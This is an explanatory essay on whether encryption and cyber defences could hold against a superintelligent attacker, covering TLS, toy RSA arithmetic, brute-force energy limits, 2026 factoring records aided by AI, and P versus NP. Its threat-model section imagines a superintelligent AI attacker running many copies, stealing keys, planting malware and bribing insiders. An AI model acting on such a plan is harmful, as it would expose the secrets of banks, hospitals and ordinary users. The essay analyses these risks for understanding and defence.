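# Whether Encryption and Cyber Defences Can Withstand a Superintelligent Attacker, and Whether AI Will Be the Main Defender

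## What does it mean for encryption or a defence to withstand an attacker?

Encryption scrambles information so that only a person or machine with the right key can read it. It is part of cryptography, which also includes ways to check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. Banks, hospitals, messaging apps and software makers all depend on cryptography, but it is only one part of computer security. Programs, chips and people handle the information before it is encrypted and after it is decrypted, and any of them can fail.

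Engineers designed encryption and the defences around it with human attackers in mind. By June 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, described AI as superhuman at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. AI systems have also begun to settle mathematical problems that resisted people for decades, and modern encryption rests on mathematical problems. This raises the question of whether these protections would hold against an attacker far more capable than any human team. The answer differs from one part of the system to another, so it helps to start by breaking an ordinary case into its parts.

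### One visit to a secure website

When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", it runs a protocol named Transport Layer Security (TLS) with the website's server. The two computers may never have met, and strangers can read and alter whatever passes between them. The current standard, which Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out in full, gets them to a private conversation roughly as follows:

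1. The browser sends a greeting with a random number, a list of the ciphers it can use, and a "key share". This is a freshly made public value whose private counterpart never leaves the browser.
2. The server picks a cipher and answers with a key share of its own. Each side combines its own private value with the other's public one, and both arrive at the same secret. From here on they encrypt what they send.
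3. The server sends its certificate, followed by a digital signature over the whole conversation so far.
4. The server adds a "Finished" message, a check value that takes the shared secret to compute. The browser verifies all of this and replies with a "Finished" message of its own.
5. The page, the password and the card number then travel under a symmetric cipher.

A symmetric cipher, of which AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) is the best known, uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. Such ciphers are fast and well understood, but the browser and website must first share a key. Cloudflare's *NIST’s pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that if a browser visiting a website for the first time simply sent the key, anyone watching would have it too. Key agreement, the exchange in the first two steps, solves this problem. It does not stop an attacker who sits between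 the browser and the website, agrees a separate key with each, and reads all their messages while passing them along.

The signature closes that gap. The server makes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Key agreement and signatures together make up public-key cryptography, the part that lets strangers deal safely with each other. But a valid signature proves only that the signer holds a certain private key, so the browser still has to learn whose key it is. It learns this from a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given website. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation the browser already trusts. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an adversary who obtains an authority's private key can create fraudulent certificates.

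A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen fingerprint, or two inputs that produce the same one. The server signs a fingerprint of the conversation, so an attacker who could produce two conversations with the same fingerprint could move a genuine signature from one to the other.

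An attacker who learns to forge signatures can impersonate websites from then on, while one who learns to break key agreement can read new traffic and any old traffic they recorded. Rescorla's standard uses new key shares for every connection, so someone who steals a server's signing key cannot use it to decrypt earlier recordings. New key shares do not help if the attacker can break the mathematics of the key agreement itself.

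### A public key small enough to break by hand

The mathematics is easiest to see in RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977. TLS 1.3 no longer uses RSA to agree on keys, but websites still use it for signatures. A common textbook example uses tiny numbers.

The owner picks two secret primes, 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The owner also picks a public exponent, e = 17. The pair (3233, 17) is the public key. To find the private exponent, the owner multiplies 60 by 52 (each prime minus one) to get 3120, then finds a number d such that 17 × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3120. Here d = 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.

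To send the message 65, a stranger computes 65^17 and keeps only the remainder on division by 3233. Repeated squaring makes this quick:

```
65^2  -> 992
65^4  -> 1232
65^8  -> 1547
65^16 -> 789
65^17 -> 789 × 65 -> 2790
```

The encrypted message is 2790. The owner raises 2790 to the power 2753, again keeps the remainder, and gets 65 back. Signing runs the other way. The owner raises 65 to the private exponent and gets 588, and anybody can raise 588 to the 17th power and see 65 come out. (Real systems hash messages before signing and add random padding before encrypting, because the bare arithmetic has known weaknesses.)

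An eavesdropper knows 3233, 17 and 2790. The owner computed the private exponent from 3120, and 3120 from the two primes, so the eavesdropper only needs to factor 3233. Dividing it by each prime in turn finds a factor at the sixteenth prime, 53. The eavesdropper then repeats the owner's calculation, multiplying 52 by 60 to get 3120 and using a few lines of Euclid's algorithm to get 2753. The eavesdropper now has the owner's private key and can read and sign everything the owner can.

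In practice, n is typically 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits. Trial division is hopeless at that size. Mathematicians have much better methods, but no published one can factor a well-chosen n that large on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that a fast method does not exist.

### Security levels, threat models and breaks

Cryptographers express strength as a security level in bits, where 128-bit security means the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. Security level is not the same as key length, as NIST's table of equivalents shows.

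| Security level | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | – | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more |

RSA keys have to be long because factoring methods are so much better than guessing the key. Against AES, guessing is close to the best anyone can do. Elliptic-curve methods, a newer family of public-key cryptography, are based on a different problem from factoring.

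Because a security level is defined by the best known attack, a new idea can suddenly lower it even if the key stays the same. In its December 2025 draft, NIST says that advances in factoring and related attacks, along with the prospect of quantum computers, have called into question the practice of expressing security as a single number. For newer algorithms, the agency prefers a comparison. Breaking an algorithm in its lowest category should be at least as hard as finding an AES-128 key by search.

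Calling a defence strong also means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and do and what the defender wants to protect. In Rescorla's threat model, TLS should provide its guarantees even when the attacker has complete control of the network. It doesn't protect against an attacker inside the laptop or the server, and it doesn't hide how much data passes unless the two sides pad their messages.

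Disk encryption has a narrow threat model. It protects against someone who gets hold of the powered-down disk, and against little else, according to the security engineer Scott Arciszewski (cited in Willison, 2024). Even a system that encrypts each customer's records can fail. In Arciszewski's example, Bob can edit an insurance company's database but cannot read Alice's encrypted data. He doesn't need to break the cipher. He copies her data over his own record and logs in to the company's website as himself, and the website decrypts the data for him.

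Academic cryptographers use "break" even for attacks that nobody could carry out. For example, an attack that takes 2^234 steps breaks a cipher designed to require 2^256. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson proposed more precise terms in *Too Much Crypto* (2019). A cipher is "attacked" when some method is faster than trying every key but still far from practical, such as one that takes 2^220 steps against a 256-bit key. It is "wounded" when an attack takes around 2^100 steps, which further progress might make practical, and "broken" at around 2^80, when somebody could realistically run the attack now or soon. Aumasson acknowledges that these categories depend on assumptions about future science, including that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Such assumptions are harder to rely on when the attacker is superintelligent.

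For the purposes of this question three grades are enough: theoretical weakness, practical attack and mass attack.

A theoretical weakness is a shortcut that nobody can use. An attack on the cipher MISTY1 takes only 2^70 steps, but the attacker must first collect all 2^64 possible input blocks, each encrypted under the victim's key. Even an attack with few enough steps to run can be impractical if it needs too much data. *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) looks at a version of the cipher ChaCha with 6 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 20. The best attack on it takes 2^57 steps, which a small cluster of graphics chips could run in minutes, but it needs about two billion gigabytes of the cipher's output. More intelligence might reduce the amount of data needed, but it would not make the victim produce that data.

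A practical attack recovers a real key or forges a real signature with resources that some attacker would be willing to commit. Many practical attacks go after one target at a time, so they threaten high-value targets such as embassies more than ordinary ones such as dental practices.

A mass attack either takes little enough effort to repeat on everyone or hits something that everyone shares. In 2012 Arjen Lenstra and colleagues gathered millions of public keys from the internet and factored 0.2% of them using only Euclid's algorithm. Poor random numbers had led different devices to choose the same prime. In the toy example, where n is 3233, suppose a second device picks the primes 61 and 47, so that its public n is 2867. A few subtractions show that the greatest common divisor of 3233 and 2867 is 61, which gives the factors of both. With real keys this takes only a moment, even though factoring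 either one alone would be infeasible.

A defence withstands an attacker if the attacker, using the means it actually has, cannot reach its goal for as long as the secret matters. For example, a one-time login code has to stay secret for a minute, while a medical record has to stay secret for a lifetime.

### What a superintelligent attacker has, and what it lacks

A superintelligent attacker here means one much better than the best human experts at mathematics, hacking and persuasion. It works quickly and can run as many copies of itself as its hardware allows. It also has or can get money to buy computers and stolen passwords, and occasionally to bribe an insider.

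The number of copies an AI attacker can run may matter as much as its intelligence. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) counts about 2,300 papers submitted in 2025 to the main archive for cryptography research and infers a community of a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred on any one branch of the newer public-key methods. Ten thousand copies of a capable model would far outnumber the researchers on such a branch, and they would follow up the tedious leads that people skip. Decades of scrutiny are weaker evidence that a method is secure if the scrutiny came from a few hundred people who also had other work.

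A superintelligent attacker still has limited time and energy, and every step of a computation uses some of both. It is also bound by mathematical proofs. The clearest example is the one-time pad, in which the sender combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key that is as long as the message and is never used again. If an encrypted bit is 1, the original bit was either 0 with a key bit of 1 or 1 with a key bit of 0, and both are equally likely. Every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so even a superintelligent attacker can learn nothing from it about which one was sent. The proof applies only under these conditions, and eavesdroppers have read messages when people reused their pads.

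AES and RSA have no such proof. In a passage that AI Frontiers quotes, Schneier imagined the superior attacker as "aliens with sufficient mathematical theory". He thought public-key methods were potentially vulnerable to them, but he could not imagine a future without symmetric ciphers.

### Three routes of attack

Such an attacker could try more computing power, better mathematics, or a way around the encryption.

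An attacker with more computing power can try more keys or run a known attack on more machines. But Schneier notes that adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work while adding only slightly to the defender's.

Better mathematics lowers the security level by providing a shortcut, such as a fast way to factor n. Longer keys help only if the shortcut still becomes much slower as keys grow.

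An attacker goes around the encryption by getting the key, or the readable text, from somewhere else. NIST compares a key to the combination of a safe, whose strength is irrelevant once an adversary knows the combination. In the website visit, the attacker might steal the server's private key, put malicious software on the visitor's laptop, or persuade an employee of a certificate authority to issue a certificate to the wrong person. Aumasson puts the chance that a reader's device has a remotely exploitable flaw close to 1, and an intruder who uses that flaw can copy every key on the machine, whatever its length. Schneier similarly distinguishes cryptography, where the mathematics favours the defender, from computer security, where the advantage can shift between attacker and defender overnight.

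### An old argument about "the easy part"

People who worry about advanced AI have argued over these routes for years. In one forum exchange, a participant who admitted to knowing little about encryption wondered whether computer security might keep humans in control of their machines. Another replied that encryption an AI couldn't break was "the easy part", provided nobody did something as foolish as WEP, an early Wi-Fi scheme known for its flaws. The hard part was everything around the encryption, which the commenter pictured as a blastproof shield held on with rivets and duct tape, with someone from marketing plugging a hole with a finger.

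A third participant strongly disagreed, because an AI might find a fast way to factor and so break encryption that depends on factoring being hard. Humans' failure to find such a method is poor evidence that none exists, and people have often been wrongly confident about this kind of thing. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a 129-digit RSA number would take around 10^15 years, but researchers factored it in less than twenty.

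The first commenter had already considered factoring. They thought humans were more likely to prove some task impossible even for a planet-sized computer than to use that proof successfully to keep a superintelligence out of a real system, which has millions of places for error and includes people. The critic then mostly agreed, but still rated a failure of the method and a failure of its implementation about equally likely. Someone else pointed out that side channels fit neither category. A side channel is information that leaks from a device's physical behaviour, such as the time it takes to decrypt, and it can reveal a key even when the mathematics is sound and the program does what its author intended.

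Past experience favours the first commenter. Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, said in his 2002 Turing Award lecture that attackers usually bypass cryptography, and Aumasson's experience supports this. But those attackers were human, and they went around the encryption because that was easier than doing new mathematics. An attacker that finds new mathematics easy might break the encryption instead. The critic's example lends this some support, since Rivest's error was too large to be explained by faster machines alone, and factoring methods had also improved.

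### The two claims under test

Neither commenter expected the AI to win by trying keys. A popular claim holds that strong cryptography is only as safe as the computing power against it. Whether enough computing power would break a strong cipher depends on energy and time. The claim also assumes that computing power is the only threat, which is false if a mathematical attack or a way around the encryption takes less effort. Schneier wrote in June 2026 that AI was changing cybersecurity but not advancing cryptography. By September, AI Frontiers had reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, including a simplified version of AES.

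The other claim, made in reply to all such worries, is that AI will mostly be deployed for defence and so will protect more than it breaks. But AI could be used mostly for defence and still break more than it protects. When a defender finds a flaw, the fix protects only the people who install it, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it on everyone else. The outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Schneier expects AI to become about as good at writing fixes as it is at finding flaws, but still says it is unclear who will win.

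## Can enough computing power break a strong cipher?

The claim that encryption is only as safe as the computing power against it is literally true of AES. The cipher has a finite number of keys, so an attacker who tried them all would find the right one, and would recognise it because decrypting with a wrong key produces gibberish. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much encrypted text an eavesdropper needs before only one key gives a sensible reading. For English encrypted with a 128-bit key, it is about 40 letters. Beyond that length, only the amount of computation needed for the search protects the message from someone guessing keys.

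### Why long keys are cheap for the defender

A 3-bit key has 8 possible values and a 4-bit key has 16, because the new bit can be 0 or 1 next to each of the old keys. Every added bit therefore doubles the list an attacker has to work through. (On average the right key turns up halfway down the list, which saves the attacker a single bit.)

The defender has one key and runs the cipher once. AES-128 puts each block of data through 10 rounds of scrambling and AES-256 through 14, so the longer key gives the defender about 40% more work but multiplies the number of keys the attacker has to search by 2^128.

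Doubling an attacker's computing power offsets only one bit of key length. A thousand times as many machines would offset about 10 bits, and a million times as many would offset about 20.

### The energy needed to count

Physics puts a price on an ordinary search. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A conventional machine that merely counts through the keys, without testing any, overwrites at least one bit per step:

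```
2^128 × 2.87e-21 J  =  9.8e17 J   (about 270 terawatt-hours)
2^256 × 2.87e-21 J  =  3.3e56 J
3.3e56 J / 3.8e26 W =  8.7e29 s   (about 3 × 10^22 years)
```

The wattage in the last line is the Sun's entire output. Counting to 2^256 would take all of it for trillions of times longer than the Sun will last. Counting to 2^128 would take 270 terawatt-hours, about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year, so Landauer's limit alone does not put AES-128 out of reach.

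Testing a key takes far more energy than counting. Bitcoin-mining chips, which do a comparable job of guessing and checking, use on the order of 10^-11 joules per guess. At that rate, 2^128 guesses would use up the world's electricity for tens of millions of years. A superintelligent attacker could presumably design better chips, but today's chips use only about 2^32 times as much energy per guess as the minimum needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Even a perfect conventional chip could therefore search keys at most 32 bits longer with the same energy, and the gain would be smaller in practice because testing a key takes thousands of operations. Running the machine in deep space, near 3 kelvin, would cut the minimum energy by a factor of about 100, which would add less than 7 bits.

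Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping enough of a record to run each step backwards. Nobody has built a reversible machine that could search keys at a useful scale, but we have to allow for one when bounding what a superintelligent attacker could do.

Such a machine would still need time and matter. Suppose a one-gram device could test 10^15 keys a second, far more than any existing device can. Searching 2^256 keys in ten billion years would take devices with a total mass of about 180 billion Suns. Searching 2^128 keys in one year would take about ten billion tonnes of these devices. That is far more than any known industry could make, but no law of physics rules it out.

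AES-128 also has a smaller safety margin when an attacker needs only one key out of many, no matter whose. If a trillion connections encrypted the same known block under different keys, the attacker could check each guess against all of them at once and expect to find a key after about 2^88 guesses. If each guess used as much energy as one hash on a Bitcoin-mining chip, the search would take less than one terawatt-hour of electricity. TLS 1.3 prevents this shortcut by mixing a different secret value into the cipher's input for each connection. Even without that protection, AES-256 would require about 2^216 guesses.

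### A cipher that survives an unlimited search

For the one-time pad, the claim is false even in theory. A version with letters shows why. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, add a random key letter to each message letter, and start again from A after Z:

```
message   H O L D        message   S E L L
key       Q F X M        key       F P X E
sent      X T I P        sent      X T I P
```

There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible four-letter keys. An attacker who intercepts XTIP and tries them all will get every four-letter string exactly once, including HOLD and SELL, and nothing in the results shows which one was sent.

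Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. For any message and any intercepted text of the same length, exactly one key turns the message into that text. If the sender chose the key uniformly at random, every message was equally likely to produce the text that the attacker saw, so by Bayes' rule the interception doesn't change the attacker's odds on any message. This is true however much computing power the attacker has. Shannon also proved that this guarantee requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

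That requirement explains why so few people use the pad. Two parties who want to exchange a terabyte in perfect secrecy must first share a terabyte of random key by another secure route, then store it safely and destroy it after use. A browser and a website connecting for the first time cannot do this. If they had a secure route for a key that long, they could often send the message that way instead.

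The pad also does not prevent tampering. An attacker who guesses that XTIP means HOLD can add the difference between HOLD and SELL to the text in transit, changing it to IJIX. The recipient subtracts the key and reads SELL. If a sender uses a pad twice, subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the key. In the 1940s American codebreakers began reading Soviet cables because a Soviet supplier had printed some pad pages more than once.

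### DES lost to computing power

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, objected at the time that a $20 million machine could search all its keys in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that such a search was feasible with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. Six months later the same machine, helped by volunteers' computers across the internet, took 22 hours.

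DES supports the claim that enough computing power can break a strong cipher better than any other famous cipher does. The shortcuts mathematicians found against it needed enormous amounts of encrypted data from the victim, so trying every key turned out to be easier. A 128-bit key has 2^72 times as many possible values as a DES key, so the machine that broke DES in 1998 would need about 10^20 years to try them all.

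### Most of the progress on RSA-129 was mathematical

Attackers try to break an RSA key by factoring the public number n rather than by trying possible keys. How long this takes depends on the factoring method as much as on the computer.

In 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed Rivest's estimate that factoring RSA-129, a 129-digit number, would take 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10^16). The 1978 paper on RSA by Rivest and his two co-inventors gave a formula for the number of steps needed by a faster method, due to Richard Schroeppel. For a 129-digit number, the formula gives about 7 × 10^17 steps, or some 23,000 years at the million steps a second that the paper assumed. In 1994 Arjen Lenstra and others, with about 600 volunteers, factored RSA-129 using a newer method, the quadratic sieve. The work would have taken about 5,000 years on one machine running a million instructions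 a second, but their combined computers finished it in roughly eight months. Better mathematics, or a better choice of it, accounts for a factor of about 10^13 in the gap between the estimate and the result, and more and faster computers account for a factor of less than 10^4.

A sieve looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder on division by n. In the earlier toy key, n = 3233, they turn up at once: 57^2 exceeds 3233 by 16, which is 4^2, so 3233 = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61. Large keys offer no such luck, and the attacker has to build the squares out of pieces. Take n = 1649:

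```
41^2 leaves 32   =  2^5
43^2 leaves 200  =  2^3 × 5^2
32 × 200 = 6400  =  80^2
41 × 43 leaves 114
gcd(114 − 80, 1649) = 17,  and  1649 = 17 × 97
```

Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is, because each prime's exponents add up to an even number. A real attack collects billions of "relations", each with a remainder that splits entirely into small primes, then solves a huge system of equations to find a set of remainders whose product is a square. The number field sieve, the best published method for large keys, uses more advanced algebra to keep the numbers small, so that more of them split.

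Its speed does not depend on how large the secret primes are, so choosing them carefully gives no protection against it. Bernstein's *Integer factorization* (2006) describes its performance as conjectured because the usual analysis relied on unproved assumptions.

### The records of 2026

In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit (829-bit) number. The computation used 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, according to Phys.org's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The record stood for more than six years, until two larger numbers were factored within 16 days of each other.

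Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 (862 bits) on 3 September 2026. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu ran the number field sieve on graphics chips (GPUs), and Cognition's AI coding agents helped write and tune the code. The sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, which gave a system of equations with 656 million rows. The whole computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and Lu estimates that the sieving cost a tenth as much as it had with the best public methods.

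On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Claude, the company's AI model, and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). He used idle GPUs, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the record to coordinating computing capacity and says no new algorithm was involved.

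To see how far these records are from a key in ordinary use, it helps to have the sieve's cost formula. Mathematicians write the running times of factoring methods as

```
L_n[a, c] = exp( c × (ln n)^a × (ln ln n)^(1 − a) )
```

where a = 1 means that the work grows exponentially with the number of digits and a = 0 means that it grows only as a power of it, which would be fatal to RSA. For the number field sieve, a is 1/3 and c is about 1.923. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so it is better at comparing two sizes of key than at counting steps.

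| Size of n | Example | Formula's value | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | RSA-250 | 2^79.1 | about 1/7 |
| 862 bits | RSA-260 | 2^80.5 | about 2/5 |
| 896 bits | RSA-896 | 2^81.9 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | retired keys | 2^86.8 | about 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | keys in common use | 2^116.9 | about 2^35, or 34 billion times |

The small gaps in the table look about right. The formula makes RSA-260 2.6 times as hard as RSA-250, and Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, expected a factor of roughly three, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. Estimates differ more for larger gaps. The formula makes a 2,048-bit RSA number about 2^36 times as hard as RSA-260, while Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, gets 2^34. At Lu's prices, factoring it would cost between about $7 quadrillion and $40 quadrillion, or from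 about 60 to more than 300 years of the world's economic output.

Efficiency gains like Lu's would have to continue for a long time to matter. A tenfold reduction in work equals a little over three doublings of computing power, and an attacker would need ten or eleven such reductions to make a 2,048-bit key as easy to break as RSA-896. If the attacker relied instead on computing power that doubled every two years, closing the gap would take 70 years. Memory is also an obstacle, because machines have to work together on a system of equations whose number of rows grows roughly as the square root of the total work. A 2,048-bit key would need more than a hundred trillion rows.

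By the same arithmetic, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost around $30 million, which many governments could afford. According to iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), AI agents from Google DeepMind found a way in November 2026 to attack such keys in batches, which cuts the average cost of breaking each further key about 30-fold.

Forecasts about computing power have also overestimated how quickly larger numbers would be factored. After factoring a 768-bit number in 2009, an international team expected 1,024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*. Seventeen years later, the public record is 896 bits. RSA-129 was factored earlier than expected because the methods changed, but the number field sieve has remained the best method since then.

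### Google's factoring algorithm

On 25 November 2026 Google published a new factoring algorithm from Cogentic, a system of AI agents that needed no human help after the first prompt. Some readers might reasonably have feared for RSA. Google's paper gives the algorithm an expected running time of at most L_n[1/3, 105], according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). The best guarantee until then was L_n[1/2, 1], which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved in 1992. Cogentic produced the new proof and a version in the proof-checking language Lean, which Google was to publish separately.

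Lowering a from 1/2 to 1/3 is a real advance in theory. The number field sieve seemed to achieve 1/3 already, but only on unproved assumptions, and Cogentic's proof does without them. The trouble for an attacker is the 105, because it sits in an exponent. For a 2,048-bit key, again ignoring smaller terms, the formulas give:

```
number field sieve (conjectured)    2^117
guarantee of 1992                   2^146
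dividing by every number up to √n   2^1024
guarantee of 2026                   2^6382
```

The new algorithm's guaranteed running time is worse than that of the crudest method. It improves on the 1992 guarantee only when n has about 60 trillion bits, which would make a public key larger than seven terabytes. The algorithm may well run faster than guaranteed, but Exame notes that the paper offers no practical comparison showing an advantage on cryptographic keys. According to Infobae, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson judged it an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption.

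### Where the claim holds

Computing power was enough to defeat DES, and it has made small RSA keys steadily easier to factor. Factoring the 512-bit number RSA-155 took a large group of contributors and a Cray supercomputer from January to August 1999, according to Wikipedia's *Integer factorization records*. In July 2026 two developers, Heinrichs and Januszewski, reported in *cuda-mpqs* that they had factored the same number on GPUs, using a descendant of the older quadratic sieve. An attacker with tens of millions of dollars can now buy enough computing power to break 1,024-bit keys as well.

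It fails for the one-time pad, and for AES-256 it fails against any attacker bound by physics who has to guess. AES-128 is safe from any foreseeable search for a single key, with less to spare against an attacker who can build at a planetary scale. (A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would reduce the number of guesses, and one running Shor's would factor n quickly.)

The security of 2,048-bit RSA is harder to judge. More machines running the number field sieve will not break it, but the 2^35 gap measures only what published methods can do. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how researchers in San Diego and Nancy cut the work of attacking a 2,048-bit key from 2^112 to 2^90 steps without factoring it. The attack works only on RSA without padding, and the attacker must make the device that holds the key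 process billions of chosen numbers. But one idea saved as much work as 22 doublings of computing power, which would take 44 years at one doubling every two years. The energy figures for AES are limited in the same way, because they assume that the attacker guesses keys and has no shortcut. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both found cryptographic weaknesses that they were keeping private, so published methods are no longer a reliable guide to what the best attackers know.

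## Could a better mathematician make encryption impossible?

An attacker without enough computing power to guess keys needs a shortcut. Nobody has proved that any cipher lacks one, except for the one-time pad and a few of its relatives. For the rest, the only evidence is that capable people have looked for a shortcut and failed. The "proofs of security" in cryptography papers are conditional. They show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve some problem, such as factoring, that the designers believe to be hard.

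A better mathematician could overturn such beliefs one at a time, which is how attacks on ciphers usually come about. In principle, a single discovery could also overturn nearly all of them.

### What P = NP would do

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an n-bit input never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n^3. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to fill in but seconds to check. Factoring is in NP because multiplying the proposed factors, such as 53 and 61 for 3233, confirms whether they are right. Finding an AES key is also in NP, because an attacker who has some text and its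 encrypted version can test a key by encrypting the text with it and comparing the results.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Stephen Cook asked in 1971 whether the reverse is true, which would mean that any solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most researchers suspect it is not, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it.

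If P does equal NP, then anyone can reverse any function that is easy to compute. Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*, gives the argument in a few lines. Suppose an attacker has an output y and wants an input x that produces it. Checking a candidate only takes computing the function, so the search is an NP problem, and by assumption it has a fast solution. Against a cipher, the attacker could recover the key one bit at a time:

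```
Does a key starting 0 turn this text into that one?     no   -> first bit is 1
Does a key starting 10 do it?                           yes  -> second bit is 0
Does a key starting 100 do it?                          no   -> third bit is 1
```

After 128 such questions, the attacker has the whole AES-128 key. The method doesn't depend on how the cipher works, so it would be equally effective against RSA, hash functions and designs nobody has invented yet, though it would still fail against the one-time pad.

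### Polynomial time can still be too slow

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. AES written as a logical formula has thousands of variables. If it has 8,192, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps for n variables would need 2^39 steps, which a laptop could manage in minutes. One that takes n^10 steps would need 2^130, more than it takes to try every 128-bit key. Even with the slower algorithm, longer keys would no longer be an easy fix, because doubling the size of the formula would multiply the attacker's work by only about a thousand. This is why the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, likewise says the damage would depend on how efficient the solutions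 were.

A proof that P = NP might not supply a usable algorithm. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs every possible program side by side and checks their outputs. If P = NP, this procedure already finds solutions in polynomial time. But it is slower than the best program by a factor of roughly 2^n, where n is that program's length in bits. Even if the best program were only 1,000 bits long, the procedure would be roughly 2^1000 times slower.

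In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, but this theoretical advance has no practical use against ciphers. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed about 25 years earlier, held that the work needed to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of rules with three variables each. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, OpenAI's algorithm takes time that scales roughly like exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. For a formula with 8,192 variables, that is about 2^3900 steps, ignoring constants, so an attacker would do far better to guess the key.

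Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). The result is still uncomfortable for cryptographers, because hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis largely on the grounds that nobody had found a faster method, and the evidence that ciphers are secure is of much the same kind.

### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

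A proof that P differs from NP would rule out one general attack, but it would not show that any cipher is secure. Factoring might still be easy, since nobody has shown it to be among the hardest problems in NP. More generally, P ≠ NP means that for some NP problems every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. Those inputs might be very rare, but encryption needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

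Finding a factor of a random whole number is usually easy, because two thirds of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 or 3. RSA needs a number that is hard to factor but whose factors the key's owner knows, so the owner makes one by multiplying two large primes.

Cryptographers capture both needs with the idea of a one-way function. A function f is one-way if:

- some algorithm computes f(x) in polynomial time for every x, and
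- any polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x), for a random x of n bits, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output.

"Negligible" means the chance eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n^2 and every other fraction of the form 1/n^k as n grows. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate one-way function.

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, because P = NP would let anyone reverse them. So a proof that some family of ciphers with ever longer keys is secure would also settle P versus NP, which helps explain why nobody has found one. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would imply that one-way functions exist.

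It is hard to say how far off such a proof might be. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow did not expect one in his lifetime from people or machines. He reasoned that a proof has to exclude every fast algorithm, and fast algorithms can work in strange ways. Mathematicians had not even ruled out an algorithm that solves such logical formulas in n^2 steps. That October, OpenAI released solutions to more than 370 problems after trying a model on about 4,000. Aaronson noticed that P ≠ NP was not among the solved problems, "surely not for lack of trying".

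### A proof about a neighbouring problem

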